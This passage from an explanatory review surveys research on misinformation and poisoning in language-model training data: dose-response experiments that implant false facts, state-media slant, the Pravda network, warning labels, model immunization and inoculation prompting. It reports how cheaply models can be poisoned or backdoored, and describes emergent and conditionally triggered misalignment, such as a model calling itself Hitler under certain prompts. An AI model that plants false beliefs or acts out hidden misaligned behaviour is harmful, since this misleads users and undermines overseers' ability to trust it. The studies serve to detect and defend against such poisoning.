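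Standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu's model trained on false statements about capital cities scored only 0.31 points lower on MMLU than its truthful counterpart, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer who checked a model only with such benchmarks would have no reason to hold it back.

The NYU team's defence screens a model's answers without changing its training data or what it has learned. It compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between medical concepts. The screen caught 91.9 percent of the harmful passages, and 81.3 percent of the passages it flagged were harmful. The method needs an existing database of accepted facts, which is available for medicine but not for a disputed election.

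### Repeating a falsehood about a known fact

Developers often keep a finished model up to date by training it further on recent text, which is called continued pretraining. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested whether repeated falsehoods at this stage could replace facts a model had already learned. The researchers used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 52 well-known facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest land animal. They used GPT-5 to produce a plausible wrong answer for each fact (here, the tiger) and checked it. They then generated statements of the right and wrong answers in the style of social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic papers.

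The models were trained only on these statements, and the researchers varied what share of them was false. With 10 percent false, the models answered wrongly 5 to 9 percent of the time. With half false, they did so 27 to 33 percent of the time, and with 90 percent or more false, over 55 percent. The largest model reached about 64 percent. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent, so wrong answers mostly replaced right ones, and the models did not become less sure. The paper's abstract gives over 55 percent for the whole range from half false to entirely false, which overstates the effect at the lower end.

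These doses are shares of the statements about one fact, not of a whole corpus, so they aren't comparable with the NYU team's. The result at 10 percent is therefore fairly reassuring. With nine true statements for every false one, the models retained most of their knowledge, and some of the remaining errors may have been unrelated to the false statements.

Models often kept the right answer through a long stretch of training and then switched abruptly. When every statement was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or at most a million tokens.

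Churina and colleagues used the logit lens, which estimates the answer a model would give if its processing stopped at a given layer. When at least half the statements were false, the average preference for the right answer lasted through the earlier layers but collapsed in layers 25 to 36, close to the output. The models may therefore still contain the fact in some form, with the late layers selecting the wrong answer. Joshi and colleagues' small network also computed a true and a false answer before selecting one. But the pattern in Churina and colleagues' models varied between questions, and some answers flipped as early as layer 9.

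The researchers tested whether patching could reverse the shift. As the altered model processed a question, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of a clean copy. This restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8 percent of cases, and it worked less well where the model's preference for the false answer was stronger. Patching helps locate the change, but it isn't a practical repair, since anyone with a clean copy could use that instead. In an earlier abstract of *Layer of Truth*, the researchers proposed measuring whether training on clean data would undo the change. That would be a more useful test, but the 2026 version reports only patching.

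The training also did broader damage. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell much further than in a control run without falsehoods. When asked to justify a false answer, models from early in training wrote coherent explanations, claiming for example that helium has four protons. Models from later in training kept the false answer but repeated themselves in a loop. Reading only 52 facts, thousands of times, is an unusually harsh way to train a model, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the ratio of false to true statements than about ordinary updates.

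### Whether size or more true text dilutes a falsehood

Developers now train on trillions of tokens, so it matters whether a falsehood's effect depends on its share of the corpus or on how many times it appears. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* reports that 100 to 500 altered examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, however large the training set. This may not hold for ordinary misinformation. The rest of the corpus usually never mentions a backdoor's trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the altered examples. But true claims about vaccines contradict false ones, and a larger corpus normally contains more true claims.

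*Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models by synthetic document fine-tuning (further training on machine-written documents that all support a chosen claim), using between 500 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to accept the false fact at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, though less plausible facts needed more. For plausible facts, repeating a small set of documents many times worked about as well as writing new ones, but the most outlandish claims also needed variety. An organised campaign that rewords one story for many sites provides both quantity and variety.

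Tian and Rizoiu tested whether larger models resist misinformation better. They trained eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on 1,000 statements for each altered fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matching copies on the true versions. All eight models trained on the false statements, whatever their size, preferred the false capital to the true one on at least 95.8 percent of direct questions.

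They also tested reliance with a game that never appeared in training. A simple program is given eight city cards and has to pick a country's capital. It sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program always follows the same rule, so only the model's answers can change its choice.

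| Model | False capital preferred on direct questions | Rise in false picks in the game, compared with truthful training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 14.4 points |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100% | 4.0 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.7 points |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 10.3 points |

The larger Qwen2.5 models relied on the falsehood less than the smaller ones. But Gemma 2, also one of the larger models, relied on it more than any model except the smallest Qwen, so model family matters as well as size. Gemma's accuracy in the game also fell by 26.4 points, far more than its false picks account for. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can end up at a third city.

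Models also sometimes switched to the false capital in games while still preferring the true one. With 500 statements per fact, the two smaller Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, and many of the games in which a correct pick changed to the false capital came from those cases. In the smallest model, the preference for the true capital had almost disappeared but had not reversed, so a direct question could not reveal the change.

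Training on more text does not necessarily weaken a falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a poisoned Qwen model for another 2,048 steps on text that left out the countries concerned, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals corrected the direct answers, but its effect on the game depended on the model's earlier training text. If false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was only 10.8 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy in the game was 82.7 percent if the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, and 88.4 percent for clean models given the same correction.

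True text on the same subject therefore seems to protect a model better during exposure than afterwards. The evidence is thin because each comparison used only three runs. The first version also swapped capitals among the countries in the study, which may have confused the model in ways that a single false claim would not.

### Arson arrests in Australia

The capitals were artificial, so Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the bushfires in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model on passages from the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The 100 passages made up 1.76 percent of the training text. The researchers then asked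 the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, usually without mentioning arson.

In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the original posts said there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the false figure of 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15.

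A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described "arrests for arson" led to false assertions in 58 percent of answers even when they gave the correct count of 24, while passages that gave the inflated count but correctly described charges led to no false assertions. The model picked up the false account of events more easily than the false figure, and the account is also the part that a fact-checking database handles worst.

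### State media in the training data

A government that controls its country's newspapers can influence language models without planning to. Its text is plentiful, repetitive and usually free to read, and censorship removes much of the text that would contradict it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two collections of Chinese state-coordinated news with CulturaX, a public training corpus. One collection was newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the other came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, or 1.64 percent, shared long sequences of words with one of the collections. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

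Only 12 percent of the matching documents in the Chinese data came from a known government or news site, so filtering by source would miss most of them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports special filtering of Russian-language data for state propaganda and points to a Latvian regulator that identifies and restricts Russian state-controlled sites. A regulator's list spares developers from judging each claim. The TildeOpen developers also filter by topic, arguing that because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as gay rights, the text that remains doesn't show what Russians think.

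State media may also make up a growing share of freely available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that, in web crawls of English text, outlets under government editorial control provided 39 percent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. State media made up 17.8 percent of all web data in Uyghur. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, while newspapers in democracies are suing to keep their articles out of training data.

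Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. The effect was largest in Chinese, but it also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese.

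The experiment measures favourability rather than falsehood, so a model that listed a government's real achievements and omitted its prisons would score as favourable without saying anything untrue. Still, it shows that post-training in one language does not necessarily remove a slant the model picked up in another.

Commercial models show the pattern this would predict. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with both translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models answering in that language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Messing, one of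 the researchers, later repeated the audits on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this favourable slant. The newer models also completed distinctive phrases from state media from memory much more often than the older ones.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of these findings has other possible explanations. For example, a model might infer from a question in Chinese that the user lives in China, and adjust its tone. The retraining experiment makes the effect of state media plausible, but only the companies can retrain their models without state media to test this.

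A similar audit of Chinese models is even harder to interpret. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked five of them about ten false claims from state-affiliated media. The models gave a wrong answer or avoided the question 60 percent of the time in English and 67 percent of the time in Mandarin. Since Chinese regulation covers these models directly, their developers may have deliberately trained them to answer this way.

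### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although The Decoder notes that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, suggested in February 2025 that chatbots were the intended audience. The group called the tactic LLM (large language model) grooming.

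In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in a third of their answers. Many people took this as proof that Pravda had got into the models' training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* makes this claim directly. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) makes it in the headline, but quotes NewsGuard as describing an attempt to infiltrate chatbots' "retrieved data", which is what a chatbot finds by searching the web while it answers. A model can repeat a page it found this way without having trained on it.

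*LLMs grooming or data voids?* repeated the test under more controlled conditions in April 2025. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from two cities, four times each. Only 5 percent of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of the citations came from Copilot. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions meant to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. An informal retest described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) had similar results. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's stories as false and linked to fact-checkers.

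All 34 answers that cited Pravda responded to narrow questions, almost entirely about details the mainstream press had not covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The researchers attribute these citations to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. On this view, better reporting on neglected subjects would help more than defences against Russian manipulation.

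The low rates are good evidence that people rarely encounter Pravda's claims in ordinary use, at least in English. They are weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist can look for a data void and fill it. The researchers accept that someone may also create a void artificially. Lawfare describes how repeated terms can spread from fringe sites until chatbots that summarise the web reinforce the story. Citing Pravda could still do harm even when the answer rejected the false claim. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting a claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third treated it as one side of conflicting reports.

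The researchers reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. This doesn't follow for training data. On a well-covered subject, true texts would outnumber Pravda's, and Churina and colleagues found that a small share of false statements had little effect. A model trained on Pravda would therefore go wrong mainly on obscure subjects too.

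### Telling training from search

A developer who filters a training corpus does not stop a chatbot from retrieving misinformation or propaganda when it searches the web. Search can also reproduce the gap between languages that Waight and colleagues attribute to training. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when users asked AI systems a question in their national language, 16.7 percent of the citations to their country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6 percent when they asked in English.

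| Evidence | Possible causes of the false or slanted answers |
|---|---|
| The NYU vaccine experiment, Churina and colleagues, Tian and Rizoiu | Training, since the researchers chose the text and compared models |
| Llama 2 retrained by Waight and colleagues | Training, for the same reason |
| State media phrases that commercial models complete from memory | Training, but this shows only that the model saw the text |
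| Favourable answers in the local language | Training data, post-training, or a guess about the user |
| NewsGuard's test and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Search, training or invention, with citations pointing to search |
| *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* | Search, since it counts the sources cited |

Asking each chatbot the same questions with web search on and off could separate the effects of search from those of training data. If a chatbot repeated a Pravda story only with search on, filtering the training data would not have helped. If it repeated the story with search off, and could also complete distinctive sentences from Pravda's articles, training would be the likely cause.

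Pravda is large enough that it could, in principle, affect a model's training. If its 3.6 million articles averaged 500 tokens and all entered a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.005 percent of it, five times the smallest dose in the vaccine experiment. Far fewer would probably get in, because developers remove duplicate pages and most of what Pravda publishes is copied.

False text that a model reads while answering can mislead it, whatever its training. *Large language models and misinformation*, from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, summarises a study in which researchers gave 20 models 3.4 million prompts containing invented medical claims. Models specially trained for medicine consistently handled these claims worse than general models did. Extra training on a subject evidently isn't enough to make a model suspicious of what it reads on that subject.

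### Careless inclusion and deliberate inclusion

Someone who wants models to know about falsehoods can reply that these experiments all presented falsehoods as true. The vaccine articles were written to pass as genuine, and the scripted Chinese news ran in ordinary newspapers, so a model could not learn from the text that anyone doubted the claims. The result could be quite different if a developer included the same claims with an account of who made them and why they were wrong. Experiments with warnings and labels test this directly. The bushfire study gives this reply some support, since models trained on corrected posts about the same events rarely asserted the arson story.

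On this reading, the evidence counts more against training a model on falsehoods carelessly than against the model knowing about them. None of these studies tested whether the affected models also became better at recognising propaganda, as Li and colleagues' models did with toxic text.

But a developer has to find a falsehood before marking it, which is as hard as finding it to delete it. If a filter or labeller missed 43 percent of the false pages, as GPT-4 Omni did, an attacker could get the same number into the training data by writing 2.3 times as many articles. By the NYU team's estimate, that would raise the cost of poisoning Llama 2 to at most $230. A developer can add reliable text on subjects that attract misinformation without first finding the false articles. The results with capital cities suggest that a developer should add this text before or while the model is trained on the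 false articles, because a later correction can fix the answer to a direct question without fixing the decisions that depend on it.

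## Training on falsehoods that are marked as false

A developer who keeps falsehoods in the training data can label each one as false. People who read such a label generally discount what follows, but a network trained to predict words might not. Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested this in *Believe It or Not*, the study of how many documents it takes to implant a false fact. They mainly wanted to know how deeply a model can come to believe something false, so they measured belief in several ways.

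### Implanting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the end of the model's training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Event after the end of the model's training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |

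For each false fact, the researchers described a world in which it was true, including background, evidence and consequences. Another language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They added the web pages to keep the model from constantly bringing up the fact. In the main experiments, each copy of the model learned only one false fact.

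They compared this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with two that take less compute. One was a persuasive system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. The other was model editing, which changes only the internal numbers that seem to store a particular fact.

One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 180°C). Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model relied on this by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They tested how firmly it held the belief by telling it that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asking it to find the errors in a text that stated the false fact, and having a second model argue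 against the fact over four turns.

Model editing did badly on nearly everything. The prompted models used the false facts in practical tasks but often retracted them when challenged. The fine-tuned models used the false facts and defended them, except for some of the egregious ones. In debates, they often tried to persuade the other model, citing details from the invented world.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still gave 450°F. It rarely switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through its reasoning.

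The researchers also looked inside the models with truth probes. A probe trained on ordinary facts mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The probe made similar errors on the prompted models, even though those models dropped the claims under pressure, so these errors are weak evidence that a model believes the claims.

In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then searched its activations for any direction that separated the false facts from true statements. The resulting probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all the events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five earlier events. The synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often, and the probes may have detected that rather than doubt in the model.

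### Why plausible falsehoods took hold

The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training. On most of the tests, this accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation between facts. The model's 1-to-10 rating of a fact's plausibility predicted much less.

The likely reason is that some false facts contradict more of a model's other knowledge than others do. The story about Dustin Johnson conflicts with some sports reports from one year. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with the orbits of the planets and with physics textbooks, and training on 40,000 documents leaves most of that knowledge in place. The model trained on the cube law had no settled belief about gravity. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

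Much real misinformation, like the golf story and unlike the cube law, contradicts little that a model already knows. The false report of 183 arson arrests in Australia, for example, contradicted nothing a model would know about fires, police or people. The claim that the Earth is flat contradicts a great deal, so it is a poor test of how well a model resists falsehood in general.

### Warnings and pretence

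In the labelling experiments, Slocum and colleagues added a warning to every synthetic document. In the shortest version, they wrote that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. In a longer version, they also summarised the false story and identified the false parts. In a third, they attributed the document to a country called Makebelievistan. They also tried warnings in synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant, and instructions to pretend that the false facts were true.

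| Label | Training text | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Short warning | Documents | Weaker for egregious facts only |
| Warning that names the false parts | Documents | Weaker for egregious facts only |
| Attribution to Makebelievistan | Documents | Weaker for egregious facts only |
| Short warning | Conversations | Weaker for egregious facts only |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | Prevented for egregious facts, and weaker for the others on some tests |
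| Instruction to pretend | Conversations | Prevented for all four classes |

The warnings therefore helped only where the model already had strong reasons to disbelieve a claim. For plausible claims they made little or no difference, even when they identified the exact error. When the researchers showed the model a labelled document and asked whether to trust it, the model easily spotted the warning and said the document was false, but this ability did not stop it from absorbing such falsehoods in training.

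In the study's main experiments, the researchers put a short meaningless tag at the start of every synthetic document and did not train the model to produce the tag. As a result, the model brought up the false fact much less often in unrelated conversations, but believed it almost as strongly. A developer who checked only whether the model volunteered a marked falsehood could easily conclude that the marking had prevented belief.

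The instruction to pretend worked much better. In the conversations, a system prompt set out the false story, called it false, and told the assistant to act as if it were true. The assistant's replies presented it as true. When the researchers removed the system prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe any of the false claims.

Slocum and colleagues think the model probably learned the material as part of a role, so training changed how it pretends but not its normal, truthful character. This fits the idea that models separate reliable from unreliable personas. However, Slocum and colleagues did not look inside the model to see where the changes occurred.

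Copying from the system prompt could be a simpler explanation for part of the result. The prompt already contained the false story, so the model could give the right replies while learning little from training. Copying can't explain all of it, because the same text at the top of a document did not fully prevent belief. A useful control would keep the story in the system prompt but leave out the instruction to pretend.

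The tests also measured only whether the model believed the false story. A model that had learned nothing from the conversations would have passed as easily as one that had learned the story in detail without believing it. Anyone who wants a model to know about falsehoods needs to tell these two cases apart, and could do so easily by asking the model to explain what a believer in the story thinks.

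### Why pretraining might be different

These results come from training a finished assistant on a large amount of text about one subject. Warning labels could work very differently in pretraining. In the experiment, every synthetic document about cakes said 450°F and carried the warning. The model could predict the documents well by learning "cakes bake at 450°F" and ignoring the warning, so training did not reward it for using the warning.

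A pretraining corpus would also contain thousands of recipes that give 350°F with no warning label, so the label would help the model predict which temperature comes next. The toy networks of Ravfogel and colleagues likewise learned to check whether a claim was true because checking lowered their prediction loss. Tian and Rizoiu's work with capital cities also suggests that true statements protect a model better when they appear alongside the false ones.

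Pretraining could also make labels less effective. A real corpus would have labels in many wordings, most false claims would have none, and the model would not yet have a settled truthful character. The simplest way to test this further would be to repeat the fine-tuning experiment with unlabelled true documents about cakes added. If the warnings then started to work, that would suggest the original failure was due more to the narrow training text than to labelling itself.

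### Labels in pretraining text

Researchers have tested pretraining labels that mark toxicity rather than falsehood. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored passages with the Perspective API and labelled many of the clearly toxic and clearly harmless ones. Their MEDA method put a score such as "toxicity: 0.1" in front of the passage, while their INST method used a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." They trained models with 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters from scratch and compared them with models trained on either unlabelled text or filtered text, in which harmless passages replaced the toxic ones.

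They then had each model continue about 100,000 prompts, with 25 attempts at each. Averaged over the four smaller set-ups, INST reduced the probability of at least one toxic continuation by 61 percent, while filtering reduced it by 17 percent. Most of INST's improvement disappeared without the non-toxic label in front of the prompt. The model had learned to write both kinds of text and to choose between them by the label, so anyone who could put the toxic label in front of a prompt could get toxic text.

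Labels did not clearly beat filtering at teaching models to recognise offensive text. In the smaller models, filtering raised the average detection score by 2.5 percent and labelling with INST raised it by 1.3 percent. In the largest, INST raised it by 12.7 percent and filtering by 11.5 percent. When Prabhumoye and colleagues instead removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection got 8 percent worse. This makes it more likely that having less text caused some of the losses Longpre and colleagues found after filtering.

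Simple labels worked better than precise ones. MEDA used only two scores, 0.1 for harmless passages and 0.5 for toxic ones, and the probability of toxic text fell by 36 percent. With exact scores, it fell by only 7 percent. If the same is true of falsehood labels, a plain "true" or "false" might work better than a fact-checker's scale with ratings like "mostly true" and "half true".

Maini and colleagues later used a similar method for safety. They inserted a marker into unsafe pretraining text and, while the model was writing, steered it away from continuations that seemed likely to lead to the marker. The model complied with about 8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 20 percent with rewriting and refusals alone.

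The extension from toxicity labels to falsehood labels is untested. A toxicity label mostly marks something the model could learn to detect from the words alone, whereas a label on a well-written false claim adds information that the text does not contain. The falsehood label is therefore more valuable if the model uses it, but harder to learn from, because the wording does little to predict it.

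### Labelling the source

Instead of judging each claim, a developer can label each text with its source, for example by putting the web address at the top of each page. The model would then have to learn which sources to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed that this kind of learning is possible. The researchers fine-tuned models on statements about what made-up names referred to. One arbitrary tag marked statements that agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and another marked statements that did not. When the models later trained on new statements, they made more use of those with the reliable tag.

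Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their own documents but did not find a strong one. The model believed the false facts to about the same degree whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer. Stating the fact clearly and consistently across documents affected belief much more than making the documents look realistic.

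The two results are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training data contained evidence that one tag was reliable and the other was not. Slocum and colleagues' documents gave the model no reason to trust a named institution more than an unnamed one about cakes. A source label should therefore help most when the corpus contains many claims from the same source that the model can compare with what it learns elsewhere. Researchers still need to test whether models would learn which of thousands of real websites to trust, and whether this would reduce belief in false claims.

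Source labels, like filtering by source, miss text that other sites have copied. Most of the state media text that Waight and colleagues found was on other sites, and a label with the web address would attribute it to the site that copied it.

### Pairing falsehoods with corrections

Developers can also pair each labeled falsehood with a correction. In model immunization, they fine-tune a finished model on these pairs so that it learns how to respond to false claims. The method is named after vaccination because the model gets a small dose of falsehoods within a larger amount of accurate text. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) describes its argument for the method as mainly conceptual, but it also reports results.

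In one study, researchers collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers (an appendix gives the number as 1,847). They mixed these with 30,609 accurate question-and-answer pairs, making the false claims 5 percent of the examples, and fine-tuned four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models' average score on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1 to 52.5 percent. They rejected 76 percent of 200 false claims they had not trained on, up from 45.8 percent, and their general knowledge hardly changed.

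In one model they also varied the dose.

| False claims in training | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The effect partly carried over to other subjects. A model trained only on health misinformation rejected 84 percent of new false claims about health, 69 percent about science and 62 percent about politics. The original models already rejected 41 to 51 percent of the mixed set of claims, so training on health may have added only 10 to 25 points on the other subjects. Raza and colleagues think models learn the typical language of misinformation, such as "some experts believe" or "the truth they don't want you to know". If so, the training would help a model reject false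 claims in a chain email, but not false claims written in the style of a news agency.

The test included no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. The researchers acknowledge that immunization might make models too ready to refuse. They also compared the immunized models only with the originals. Training on the accurate question-and-answer pairs alone, or on the corrections without the false claims, might have produced some of the same gains, so the results don't show that the falsehoods themselves were useful.

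Immunization also differs from labeling falsehoods in pretraining because it teaches the model to answer a false claim with a correction, which is close to what an assistant needs to do. But the model sees only short claims, so it has to learn the believers' own arguments from other data.

### Inoculation prompting

The instruction to pretend resembles inoculation prompting, a method researchers developed to limit the bad behaviour a model picks up in training. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, often starts to misbehave in other ways, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) largely prevented it by adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and removing it afterwards.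 The model still learned to write the flawed code.

The method can be selective. In a harmless example, the researchers trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals.

Their explanation is that the prompt makes the unwanted trait unsurprising. If the prompt already leads the model to expect Spanish, the Spanish words in the training answers cause little prediction error, so training changes the model's general behavior less. Two findings support this. Prompts that did not describe the trait had no effect on emergent misalignment. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the more it suppressed that trait afterwards.

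A label can get the meaning it needs from earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with the prompt "You are Bob". This suppressed the Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. "You are Alice" was less effective at suppressing the capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

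The main weakness is that the behaviour can come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on flawed code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The model behaved well on the usual tests but misbehaved when a system prompt called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same system prompt did not have this effect on the original model. In another experiment, they trained the model on facts from Hitler's life, with a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After this training, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could make the model call itself Hitler.

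One of their datasets, Obvious Lies, comes close to misinformation because it pairs 6,000 trivia questions with confident wrong answers. The training prompt described a model that answers trivia questions incorrectly and handles everything else truthfully. When the same prompt was used at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 21.6 percent of unrelated questions if another model had written the wrong answers used in training, and to 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written them, prompts that were only similar or opposite in meaning to the training prompt had no observed effect. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721 with a harmless, similar prompt. Leakage therefore depends on the model and the training text. These tests measured general misbehaviour and did not check whether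 the models had come to believe the wrong answers.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Riché and Warncke. Training with a fixed prompt can make any trait depend on that prompt, even traits the prompt doesn't mention, so some of the apparent success may come from testing the model without its training prompt. The same objection applies to the pretending assistant, which was trained with a system prompt and tested without it. Slocum and colleagues' result would be stronger if the model also disbelieved the false facts under prompts similar to the original.

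If falsehood labels leaked in this way, the risk would probably be greatest in conversations about misinformation, because a user who asks whether a rumour is false uses much the same words as a label that calls it false. Tests of any labelling scheme should therefore include questions from people trying to check a claim, as well as neutral questions about the subject.

### Giving a label its meaning before post-training

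Inoculation prompting relies on what a model already associates with the words of the prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to create the association, using a word that had no prior meaning. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about a "quarantine" mode, in which AI systems may misbehave so that researchers can study them. They mixed in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.

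The documents are a good example of marked falsehood. In one, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the assistant suggests rest, ibuprofen and ice. A researcher then explains in a note that the pain and heaviness could be signs of a heart attack, and that the assistant is in quarantine mode and would normally tell the user to get emergency help.

After teaching the model to hold conversations, the researchers fine-tuned it on 18,447 examples of risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. When they tested it without the prompt, it gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model trained with the same system prompts but not on the quarantine documents. On other tests, it misbehaved 17 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the other model. So the prompt worked only because earlier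 training had given it a meaning. The model also kept harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German or in verse.

This is encouraging for labels, but the method isn't ready for use. It did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to the training prompt brought back some of the bad behaviour. An ordinary inoculation prompt prevented risky advice better and wider misbehaviour about as well. O'Brien and colleagues also measured the model's behaviour but not its beliefs. Their model might have come to believe that ibuprofen and rest are reasonable treatment for a heavy left arm, and learned not to say so. Slocum and colleagues' tests could show whether this happened.

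### Treating every statement as someone's claim

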